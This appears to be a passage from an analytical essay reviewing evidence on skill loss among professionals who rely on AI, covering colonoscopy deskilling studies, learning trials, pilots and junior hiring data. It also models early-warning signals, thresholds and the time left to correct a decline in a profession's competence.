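The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from a study of Polish endoscopists, whose detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared the three months before and after four centres introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen. Because the centres then used the AI only on some days, the study could compare 795 colonoscopies from before its introduction with 648 done without it afterwards. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

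The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many colonoscopies as before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal variation could have affected the results.

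One result in the paper makes the change in patients a serious possibility. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas (precancerous growths) in 25.3% of colonoscopies, below the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI. Either they had lost so much skill that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

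Pedersen and colleagues, who included one of the Polish study's researchers, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

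The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the Polish doctors' unaided work got worse, they were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. The loss may therefore be temporary, in which case it is closer to inattention than to forgetting, and the relearning rate is high. In the models of AI reliance, a high relearning rate makes it easier for a dependent population to return to working alone.

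The Norwegian trial can't settle this, though. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a lasting fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish fall. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. The less experienced doctors had also gained more than a year of practice since the start, which could hide a loss.

Training with AI may not hurt endoscopists' later skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained without it, but they compared only six doctors.

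Skill loss looks worse when people depend for longer on a tool that does more of the work. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The colonoscopy AI only marks spots on a screen and leaves the doctor to do the examination, so the accountants' experience may be the better guide to professions in which AI does the whole job.

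### Unaided skill: people who learn with AI

In several studies, people learned something with or without AI and were then all tested without it. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 52 mostly junior software engineers worked with an unfamiliar programming library. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly gave or denied AI to 211 undergraduates who studied a technical topic and wrote an essay on it. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compares 55 students who wrote programs with and without ChatGPT. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews earlier work, including Bastani and colleagues' trial of AI mathematics tutors in secondary schools.

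| Trial | People | Unaided score, AI group against the others | Tested | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 52 engineers | 50% against 67% | Minutes later | Small, and no later test |
| *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* | 55 students | 39% against 52% | 48 hours later | Small; AI group spent less time on the work |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | 54% against 50% | A week later | A single 35-minute lesson |
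| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 pupils | 17% lower | In a later exam | Pupils, not trainees in a profession |

Time spent on the task explains part of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same 35 minutes, and students who had AI spent a little less of it writing and a little more reading. The programming students with ChatGPT finished one task in about six minutes on average, while the others took more than eleven. But the engineers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner than those without it, so time can't explain much of their lower score.

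How people use the AI seems to matter more. In Anthropic's trial, twelve engineers let the AI write or debug most of their code, and the average quiz scores for these ways of working were below 40%. Another twelve asked it to explain the code or asked only about concepts, and averaged 65% or more. Contractor and Reyes likewise found that students who had the AI draft their essays lost their advantage within a week. These people chose how to use the AI, so the better learners may have asked better questions. The best evidence that the way of using it matters comes from a randomized experiment. Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned a version of the mathematics tutor that gave hints instead of solutions, and found no clear loss.

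Employees have less reason than students to ask for hints, since employers pay for the finished code. The newest tools also leave people less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game with either an agent that edited the code or a chatbot that offered only general snippets. Students with the agent built more accurate games but understood their own code much less. Beginners with the agent handed in code as accurate as the experts'. The test measured understanding of one program rather than general programming skill, and both groups had some AI, so the study offers little evidence of how people would do without it.

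Two studies come closer to professional practice. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers drafted with an AI assistant and then worked without it. The senior lawyers did better afterwards, but the junior ones didn't. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Practice that looked AI-assisted was associated with slower skill growth for most users, but not for those who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Perhaps the ban gives people a reason to learn, but these contests also select people who were already learning well.

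Fan concludes that no study yet supports a claim about a whole population in either direction. The trials are small, and the companies with data on millions of users don't test what those users can do alone. I agree with this conclusion about the average effect. For societal competence, the evidence on patent lawyers is more worrying, because a profession's experts can stay skilled for years while its juniors fail to catch up.

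### Unaided skill: pilots

Airline pilots have worked with capable autopilots for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and removed automation step by step. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. The sample was small, and because there was no earlier test of the same pilots, the study is stronger evidence that some skills were weak than that they had declined.

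American rules require airline pilots to make at least three take-offs and landings every 90 days, though they may do these in a simulator. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. The same year it adopted a rule that, from March 2019, required simulator training in stalls, unreliable airspeed readings and slow manual flight.

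The rules have ensured that every pilot gets some practice, but it is much less clear that they have improved manual flying. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly equipped to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand, and lacked a good process for assessing whether pilots could still do so. The FAA therefore couldn't tell whether its 2013 advice had changed anything. The compulsory exercises also concentrate on handling the aircraft, while the pilots in the simulator struggled most with navigation and diagnosis.

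Aviation shows that skill can fade without a profession collapsing. Automation removed the flight engineer from most new airliners in the 1980s, but the law still requires two pilots, so airlines have to keep recruiting and training them. Radiology and software development have no similar rule to maintain the number of jobs.

### Number of entrants

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the American payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Employers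 mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

The cause is disputed. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) blame rising interest rates. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) reports their argument that the turning point came months before ChatGPT. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) supports their timing with evidence that graduates were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates before ChatGPT's release. It also cites researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who found that advertisements for junior and senior posts in these occupations fell at similar rates.

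Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. They acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they control for education and is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) lists other studies that find no distinct fall in junior hiring since ChatGPT's release. Interest rates alone can't easily explain the continued widening, but nobody knows how much of the 19% is due to AI.

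The contrast between young and older workers is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) mentions the objection that a general hiring slowdown can produce the same contrast. About a quarter of workers aged 22 to 25 turn 26 each year, and new hires have to replace them. If employers cut all hiring by a fifth, the number of workers in this age group falls by up to a fifth within four years. The number in their forties hardly changes, because few of them are recent hires.

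A profession shrinks by the same amount whether employers meant to avoid juniors or just stopped hiring. The cause matters for recovery, because hiring should return if high interest rates caused the drop and then fall, but may not if AI is doing the work. Suppose the 19% became a permanent cut in the intake of a profession of 1,000 people with 30-year careers. It would take in 27 people a year instead of 33 and shrink linearly, by about six people a year, until it levelled off at 810 after 30 years. The loss could be smaller, because some of the missing 22-year-olds may enter the profession at 27.

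The number of people preparing to enter computing has also fallen. The National Student Clearinghouse, which collects American enrolment data, has reported that computing enrolment fell while total undergraduate enrolment grew slightly. The fall was steeper among graduate students. The figures don't show why. AI is a likely reason, but graduate programmes may also have lost students from abroad.

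Falling enrolment does not prove feedback, because students could be reacting to worse news about jobs. Enrolment in American computer science has also recovered from a steep fall before. The Computing Research Association, which surveys university departments, counted about half as many new majors in 2007 as in 2000. Enrolment later climbed to record levels, but by then the jobs had come back.

### Training capacity and feedback

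Almost nobody has measured training capacity directly. The closest evidence is *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), in which software developers compared their work with and without AI. With AI, they reported talking through problems with peers less and getting somewhat less feedback on their code. Juniors learn from seniors in such conversations. These reports are the developers' own impressions, and nobody tested whether their juniors had learned less. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that firms that hold back on hiring will weaken the apprenticeships that produce their experts. This is plausible, but the paper is a conceptual argument with no new data.

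Some of this evidence shows decline, most clearly in what people learn when AI does the work for them and in the hiring of young workers, but none of it shows that the decline is self-reinforcing. That would require evidence that losing some practitioners, or some skill, causes further losses. The payroll data show a gap that widens while AI improves, but steadily rising outside pressure would also produce this pattern. Falling enrolment may even dampen the decline, because fewer graduates would compete for the remaining entry-level jobs.

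One experiment has tested a link in the feedback loop that models of AI reliance assume. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, some of them with an AI that would give the answer. When they later worked alone, those who had used the AI solved fewer problems and gave up more readily than the others. If people who give up sooner also turn to AI sooner, reliance would lead to more reliance. But the experiment took AI away instead of letting people choose it again, so it can't show how strong the feedback is or whether its gain exceeds 1.

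The evidence also comes mostly from large fields, where a minimum size for training is least likely to matter. If American computer science loses a fifth of its students, some small departments may close, but many will remain. A specialty with 400 practitioners is more vulnerable if its only school needs 12 students a year to stay open. The specialty normally has about 13 vacancies a year, and the same 19% cut in hiring would leave 11. The school would then close in the first year unless someone paid for the one empty seat, whereas the large profession in the earlier example would settle at 810 members.

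## Whether a threshold can be recognised before it is crossed

Anyone who knows the school's minimum class size can calculate the threshold for the specialty with one school. Most professions have no such figure, and nobody knows their critical number, if they have one. Ecologists have the same problem with lakes and fish stocks. Some look for warning signs in how a system fluctuates, which doesn't require knowing where the threshold is.

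### Critical slowing down

A system recovers more slowly from small shocks as it nears its tipping point, like a ball in a valley whose floor is flattening out. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues explain in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009) that this "critical slowing down" happens in any continuous model in which a stable state merges with an unstable one. The recovery rate usually starts to fall long before the tipping point and reaches zero there.

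Shocks hit real systems all the time, so slow recovery leaves traces in ordinary records. If y is the distance from the stable state, a simple model is

y(next year) = a × y(this year) + new shock

where a is the share of a deviation that remains after a year. As recovery slows, a rises towards 1, and each year looks more like the year before. Old shocks also pile up on top of new ones. If the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of σ, the variance of y is

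σ²/(1 − a²)

which grows without limit as a approaches 1. The two classic warning signs are therefore a rising correlation between successive measurements and larger fluctuations. Scheffer and colleagues simulated the same equation that describes the overgrazed pasture. The standard deviation rose from 0.016 far from the tipping point to 0.091 near it, and the correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.90.

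Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, looked for these signs in living yeast populations. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their walls, so each cell feeds partly on sugar its neighbours release. Sparse populations therefore grow more slowly, which is an Allee effect. Every day the researchers moved a small part of each culture, such as 1/750, into fresh medium and discarded the rest, so stronger dilution acted like a higher death rate. When they kept between 1/500 and 1/1,600 of the culture, dense populations survived and sparse ones died out. When they kept less than 1/1,600, every population collapsed.

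They then tracked at least 46 cultures at each dilution for five days. Near the tipping point, deviations in density persisted for more than a week, up from less than two days. A day of salt wiped out the cultures there, while weakly diluted cultures survived it. The standard deviation of the density also more than doubled near the tipping point, and it grew more than fourfold relative to the average density. The average had therefore probably fallen by about half, so a simple count would have given some warning too.

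The experiment is good evidence that critical slowing down happens in real populations. But the researchers had dozens of copies of the same population and held the death rate constant while they measured. A country has only one radiology profession to measure, and AI keeps changing during the measurements.

### How long a profession takes to show it

The two invented professions from the fishery models show how strong the signal could be. Recovery time here means the time a small deviation takes to shrink to 37% of its original size. It equals

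1/(N × the fall in growth per head for each extra member)

At an exit rate of 3%, the depensatory profession has 800 members, and each extra member lowers growth per head by 0.0001. Multiplying the two gives a recovery rate of 0.08 a year, so the recovery time is 1/0.08, or 12.5 years.

| Exit rate | Depensatory: members | Recovery time (years) | Gradual: members | Recovery time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
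| 0% | 1,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 3% | 800 | 12.5 | 700 | 14 |
| 3.5% | 741 | 19 | 650 | 15 |
| 3.9% | 663 | 48 | 610 | 16 |

As the exit rate rises towards the tipping point at 4%, the recovery time of the depensatory profession increases almost tenfold, while that of the gradual one increases by about two thirds. A single measurement would be of little use, because the depensatory profession, the one at risk, recovers faster than the gradual one until the exit rate passes about 3.2%. Only the trend distinguishes them, and most of the increase comes just before the tipping point.

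Measuring the trend takes decades. The correlation between successive yearly headcounts rises from 0.82 at an exit rate of zero to 0.98 at 3.9%. Telling these two values apart with reasonable confidence would take about 60 years of headcounts at each exit rate. Counting every month would save only a few years, because the precision of the estimate depends on how many times the profession has been disturbed and recovered. Telling an exit rate of 0% from one of 3% would take about 175 years of headcounts at each rate.

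Chance could also tip the profession before the exit rate reaches 4%. If the number of people joining or leaving varies by about ten a year, then at an exit rate of 3.9% the headcount will typically stray about 50 from its stable value of 663. The critical number is only 126 below that value. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) explains that the expected wait for such an accident gets shorter near the threshold. It also shows that in systems with several interacting parts, the classic warning signs may emerge only very close to the tipping point. A profession has several such parts, including its headcount, skill and teachers.

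The method also assumes that conditions approach the threshold slowly. When the exit rate jumped from 3% to 5% in the earlier example, the profession's previous record could not have provided any warning. In one of Lambiotte's simulations, the benefit of AI rises steadily from 0.1 to 1.2 over about two years. The tipping point is at 0.82, but AI use reaches half the population only about 29 weeks later, when the benefit is 1.11.

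Warning signs can also be false alarms. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the signs although they have no critical transition. Even when a real threshold is near, the signs don't indicate whether crossing it would be hard to undo. The gradual profession, for example, would also slow down without limit as its exit rate approached 10%, yet it has no hysteresis. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) found that common indicators can have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions. Indicators built on a model of the particular system did better, but nobody has a tested model of a profession.

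### The dispute over thresholds in nature

In 2020 a group of ecologists asked whether thresholds show up in field data. They combined 36 meta-analyses containing 4,601 measurements of how ecosystems respond to pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. In 23 of the 36, the response changed as the pressure increased. If ecosystems often flipped from one state to another, the responses should have formed two clusters, but they didn't in any of the 36. The spread of responses changed significantly in eight, and the pattern fit a new kind of response above a threshold in only three of those. The group concluded that thresholds are so hard to detect that ecosystem managers shouldn't rely on them.

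Other ecologists replied that failing to find thresholds in noisy, pooled data does not show that they are absent. If every lake tips at a different level of pollution, the average over many lakes is a smooth curve. Noise can hide thresholds too, and in the first group's own simulations, moderate noise removed almost all of their test's power to detect two clusters. The critics also pointed to many individual ecosystems where researchers had observed thresholds. The first group accepted those cases but replied that nobody knows how many other ecosystems researchers had examined without finding a threshold, since such results rarely get published.

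The pooled data are fairly good evidence against a sharp threshold at the same pressure in many ecosystems, but weak evidence about any single ecosystem. Likewise, pooling data from many professions probably won't reveal one safe limit on AI use, and a smooth average wouldn't show that every specialty is safe. The smooth fit to national school scores in *The enrichment paradox* doesn't settle the question either.

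The two groups also disagreed about what to do when a threshold may exist but nobody can locate it. The critics argued that knowing about the risk makes people more careful and more willing to cooperate. The first group replied that official limits tend to become targets, as when governments set fishing quotas at the top of the recommended range, and that slow damage below the limit then goes unnoticed. The experiments with threshold public goods support the first group, because participants facing an uncertain threshold often gave too little to avoid the loss. Officials can also move a limit, as Canada did for northern cod.

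Lakes provide the best field evidence for warning signs. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment in which researchers gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years and compared it with a neighbouring lake. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review, describes a lake whose sediments show that it flickered between clear and murky water for years before turning murky permanently. In both cases, researchers were either causing the shift or already knew it had happened. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023), by O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, concludes that such signals are of limited use when applied to data from real lakes.

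Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, tested the warning signs on honeybees. In simulated colonies, the signs became statistically detectable after about four years, but mites can destroy a colony in one or two. The researchers also used temperature records from ten real hives in Italy, five of which collapsed, to score how well each indicator separated those five from the rest. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Rising variance and correlation scored between 0.32 and 0.53. A falling average temperature scored highest in both sets of data, with 0.57 for daily data and 0.66 for readings every 20 minutes, though ten hives are too few for precise scores.

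### Entrants, age structure and trainers

A profession is easier to observe than a bee colony, because people can count its entrants and test its members. In the earlier example of a profession with 1,000 members and 25-year careers, employers halve their intake from 40 to 20 a year. Suppose a member needs ten years of experience to qualify as a trainer.

| Years after the cut | Entrants per year | Practitioners | Share in their first five years | Qualified trainers |
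|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 1,000 | 20% | 600 |
| 1 | 20 | 980 | 18% | 600 |
| 5 | 20 | 900 | 11% | 600 |
| 10 | 20 | 800 | 13% | 600 |
| 15 | 20 | 700 | 14% | 500 |
| 25 | 20 | 500 | 20% | 300 |

The number of entrants falls first, but it is also the measure most likely to raise a false alarm, since it falls in recessions too. The smaller the cut, the longer it takes to confirm. If chance alone makes the intake vary by about six people a year, a 19% drop, from 40 to about 32, would take around three years to distinguish from normal variation.

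The age structure changes clearly within five years, but this warning sign gradually disappears. By year 25, beginners again make up 20% of the profession, although its headcount has halved. A normal age structure is therefore reassuring only if headcount has also been steady.

The number of trainers doesn't change for ten years, and their ratio to everyone else rises, so a professional body that watched only this number would notice the problem a decade late. Lovett (2026) similarly expects the loss of experts to become measurable only over 10 to 20 years. Until then, the experts still working make expertise look stable. Lovett's paper shares its main title, *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, with Kallel and El Louadi's.

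### Testing people without AI

Unaided skill can fall within months, so testing it may give earlier warning than the headcount. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) proposes keeping some tasks free of AI and measuring how well people do them. Repeating the measurement after a period of heavy AI use shows how fast skill erodes, and repeating it after renewed practice shows how fast people relearn. The relearning rate deserves more attention than it gets, because in Lambiotte's model it determines whether a dependent population can return to working alone.

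A single hospital usually has too few cases for such a test. To have an 80% chance of confirming a drop in the detection rate as large as the one in the Polish colonoscopy study, researchers need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the change and 820 after it. A clinic that does 100 a year without AI would take about eight years to collect the second set, so hospitals would have to pool their results.

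Results from real cases are also hard to interpret. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists published objections to the Polish study, including that it didn't report how long doctors spent examining the bowel as they withdrew the instrument. Neither the number of precancerous growths found per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced ones fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Giving every doctor the same recorded cases each year would remove the differences between patients, but it would test only their ability to spot growths, not their handling of the instrument.

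AI outages test unaided skill under real conditions, but they come at random and may come too late. If an AI is available 99.9% of the time, someone who works 2,000 hours a year spends about two of them without it. The cases where an AI fails may also be unusually hard, which would make people's skills look worse than they are. Planned sessions without AI avoid both problems and also give people practice. In the simulations of *The enrichment paradox*, even periodic AI failures strengthened human capability.

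### Misleading averages and AI-assisted output

An average score can improve while a profession declines. Suppose that in the profession with the halved intake, people with less than ten years' experience score 60 on an unaided test and everyone else scores 90. The average is 78 before the cut and 82.5 ten years later, because beginners make up a smaller share of the profession. After 25 years the average is 78 again, but there are half as many practitioners. Comparing each intake with earlier intakes at the same stage of their careers avoids this problem.

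An average also doesn't show who has the skill. Lambiotte tested how well different measures predict whether a simulated population will end up fully reliant on AI. In one set of runs, always guessing the more common outcome was right 55% of the time, and predictions based on average skill were right 81% of the time. Accuracy rose to 97% when the calculation also included the average skill of AI users, the average skill of people who work without AI, and how much skill varies within the second group. Professional bodies should therefore report test results separately for people who work without AI, recent adopters and long-term users.

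Headcount has the opposite weakness, since it includes people who have kept their jobs but lost their unaided skill.

The quality of finished work, which employers already have, is the least useful measure. In Lambiotte's main model, AI-assisted work is worth the same whatever the user's skill, so skill can't be inferred from output. In practice output probably does reflect skill to some extent, but a better AI can raise output while skill falls. Temperature was a similarly poor measure in the beehives, because bees regulate it. In several hives it stayed steady for weeks while the colony shrank.

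People's own reports of skill loss are not much more reliable. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) notes that working through an AI can make people feel they have practised when they have not, and that practitioners often play down how much skill they have lost.

Lovett suggests planting plausible errors in AI output and recording how many people catch them. An employer can do this during normal work because the AI stays switched on. The test should count the errors people correct, rather than just the errors they notice. Lovett cites an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which 81% of participants noticed errors in an AI's recommendations, yet they went on following bad advice.

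### Looking at smaller groups

All these measures can reveal a decline, but none can show whether it will become self-reinforcing. To judge that, planners need to know whether the profession's growth rate per member falls as the profession shrinks. As with fish stocks, the profession's own record would probably show this too late.

Comparing smaller groups might reveal a threshold sooner. Scheffer and colleagues point out that researchers who can watch many similar systems tip, such as lakes, may learn from experience where the thresholds are. A health ministry could compare regions that have 40, 100 and 400 radiologists and similar demand. If the smallest regions trained the fewest new radiologists per existing radiologist, that would be evidence of depensation. But trainees often leave small regions for large teaching hospitals, so a low number may only mean that a region's future radiologists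 are training elsewhere.

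## How long correction stays possible

If comparisons between regions did reveal a critical number of practitioners, they would do so only after some regions had become small. Such late knowledge is still useful if there is time left to act on it, as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects there will be. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, one argument is that the public distrusts AI and will probably react, given time, once its power is clearly visible. Applied to competence, this argument needs four premises:

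1. People see the decline.
2. They see it before the point of no return, the moment after which a stated, affordable measure no longer restores competence.
3. Institutions act faster than the decline proceeds.
4. Their action restores the competence.

### Testing the premises

A response to a decline in competence would take 13 years if people needed three years to tell the decline from normal variation, five to pass a rule and bring it into force, and five to train the first replacements. A rule can take longer than five years to come into force, as the FAA's rule on simulator training for pilots did.

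The argument mostly holds if a profession loses the same number of practitioners each year. A profession of 1,000 that loses 20 a year will have lost 260 if the response takes effect after 13 years. Each further year of delay adds another 20 people to train, and no year of delay does more harm than another until there are no teachers left.

With a benefit threshold, the third premise can fail while the fourth holds. The night service that loses one of its 20 practitioners a year runs only 7% of the time after eight years, so a response in year 13 comes at least five years too late for its patients. Hiring enough people at that point restores the service but does not help the patients who needed surgery in the meantime. If an AI keeps the service running during those years, nobody sees a closure, and the shortage becomes apparent only when the AI stops.

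In a depensatory profession, the second and fourth premises are either both true or both false, because a measure that would have worked above the critical number fails below it. The first premise is doubtful under all three patterns if people keep their jobs but lose the skill to do them without AI.

The law does little to make anyone check whether human overseers are still competent. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, note that the EU AI Act tells organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. However, the Act doesn't say how those people should stay competent while AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they have. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) is therefore slightly unfair to the Act when it says that such oversight rules require a human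 to be present without specifying the conditions of that human's competence.

### The deadline in years

The depensatory profession from the fishery models shows how much the deadline for correction can vary. At an exit rate of 3%, the profession holds steady at 800 members. The table shows how many years each measure keeps working after the exit rate rises.

| Measure | Exits have risen to 5% | Exits have risen to 10% |
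|---|---|---|
| Return exits to 3% | 54 | 11 |
| Cut exits to 2% | 63 | 14 |
| Stop all exits caused by AI | 75 | 19 |

Doubling the exit rate from 5% to 10% cuts the time until the first deadline to about a fifth. At 800 members, the profession grows by 3% a year before losses to AI, so it shrinks by 2% a year at the 5% exit rate and by 7% a year at the 10% rate.

Subtracting the 13-year response time leaves 41 years to spare at 5%, so the argument that gradual harm leaves time to respond looks very strong. At 10%, the response comes two years too late, when about 344 practitioners remain. Returning exits to 3% is then no longer enough, because they must fall below 2.4%.

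A faster decline is also easier to see. At 10% the profession loses more than 50 people in the first year, which would be hard to mistake for chance. But even if detection took one year instead of three, the response would arrive in year 11, just as the deadline expired. Detection is only a small part of the delay, so better monitoring would not help much unless rules and training plans were ready beforehand.

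These figures are for an invented profession, and nobody knows how long correction would stay possible in a real one. They do show that a decline described as "gradual" can leave decades to correct it or no time at all.

### The price of being late

Even the 41 spare years are misleading, since a correction just before the deadline works extremely slowly. The next table follows the 5% case.

| Year of correction | Practitioners left | Exits must fall below | Years to regain 750 members if exits return to 3% |
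|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 688 | 4.0% | 14 |
| 30 | 559 | 4.0% | 36 |
| 50 | 431 | 3.3% | 79 |
| 60 | 350 | 2.4% | Never |
| 70 | 252 | 1.0% | Never |
| 80 | 154 | No rate is low enough | Never |

A society that wants to return to 750 practitioners within a 25-year career must correct the exit rate by about year 19. If its response takes 13 years, it has six years to spare instead of 41.

Recovery is still possible after the 54-year deadline, but it requires larger interventions. In year 60, a government could cut exits below 2.4%, or return them to 3% and persuade more than 50 former practitioners to come back. In year 80, returning exits to 3% would work only if the government also brought in about 250 trained people from elsewhere. Recovery is impossible only if no such people exist and nobody can relearn the work without them.

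In the model of shared knowledge by Acemoglu and colleagues, correction also requires stronger measures the longer society waits. At first a cap on the accuracy of AI advice is enough, later the cap works only after a temporary ban, and in the end even a permanent ban fails. Acting early avoids the need for a ban, which is much harder to get people to accept than a cap.

### A simulated time to irreversibility

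One paper attaches dates to the point of no return. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulates how well human institutions can still contest the decisions of very advanced AI. Their capacity, C, changes each year by

C(next) = C × (1 − δD − α)

where D is the share of decisions that people delegate, δ is the erosion this causes, and α is a further loss that applies only when the capacity goes unused. With δ = 0.08 and α = 0.09, capacity falls below a threshold of irreversibility after about 18 years. Procedural safeguards, such as registers for challenging AI decisions, extend this to 25 years, and protected budgets for long-term work extend it to 38. Without these safeguards, other values of δ and α give anything from 8 to 50 years.

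Sahoo's equation has no recovery term. It multiplies capacity each year by a number that is never above 1, so capacity can only fall or stay level, and any constant amount of delegation eventually takes it below any threshold. Sahoo treats the fact that a threshold appears under every set of parameters as a sign of robustness, but the equation guarantees this result. The equation also can't produce the recovery that Sahoo reports for the full package of reforms.

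The calibration is weak too. Sahoo claims that complex skills fade by 10% to 20% a month without practice, citing an article called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. Those losses would compound to between 72% and 93% a year, but the model uses 9%. The source for the loss of capability when organisations change leaders is a paper about superintelligence and corporate capitalism.

The test against historical data uses American federal spending on prevention, which Sahoo puts at $150 billion in 2007, or about 86% of all federal spending. That would make the whole budget about $174 billion, but it was more than $2 trillion. The figures of 18, 25 and 38 years are therefore no guide to how long real institutions have.

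One of Sahoo's arguments holds despite these problems. Auditing and challenging AI decisions takes expertise, so the procedures meant to correct a loss of competence may weaken as the loss proceeds. This counts against the third premise, because the 13-year delay could grow the longer people wait.

### What each remedy changes

Proposals for preserving competence act on different quantities, so they don't all stop working at the same time.

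| Remedy | What it changes | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| A required share of unaided work | How fast people forget | Best while people are still skilled |
| Support for people who return to unaided work | How fast they relearn, or what they earn meanwhile | Even after most skill is gone, at a higher price |
| Pooling of human knowledge | How much others gain from what one person learns | While people still learn things worth sharing |
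| Less precise AI advice | The reward for learning | While shared knowledge is above its critical level |
| A paid reserve of practitioners | The minimum number who stay in practice | Only if it exists before society needs it |
| Periodic rebuilding | Demand for the skill at known dates | If the interval is shorter than a career |

Doing a small amount of work without AI helps little. In the simulations in *The enrichment paradox*, making people do 10% of their work unaided raises their final capability only from 0.16 to 0.22.

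According to Gan and Gan, American rules require a licensed nuclear reactor operator to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty, and every operator takes an annual test. A similar scheme for professions that use AI would need a minimum amount of unaided work, a regular unaided test, and a period of supervised work for anyone who falls short of the minimum.

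Tests without AI can also preserve skill by selecting the people who have kept it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* proposes this as a reason to keep AI out of qualifying rounds for elite programming contests. But selection doesn't help weaker programmers who hand their practice to AI, and they may fall further behind. Such a test helps preserve a society's competence only if enough people pass it.

Once a population depends on AI, slowing forgetting comes too late, so Lambiotte suggests training for people who return to unaided work. In the earlier example, bringing a dependent population back to unaided work took a top-up of 1.18 times an expert's output per person. Training that doubled the speed of relearning would lower this to 1.01. The reduction is useful, but the top-up would still be about twice what is needed to keep a population of experts in practice.

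Pooling knowledge avoids the political problem of making AI worse, but its benefits depend on which AI system does the pooling. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improve what people learn, and that replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse in at least one respect. A profession that pools its knowledge through one general chatbot may therefore lose some of the benefit.

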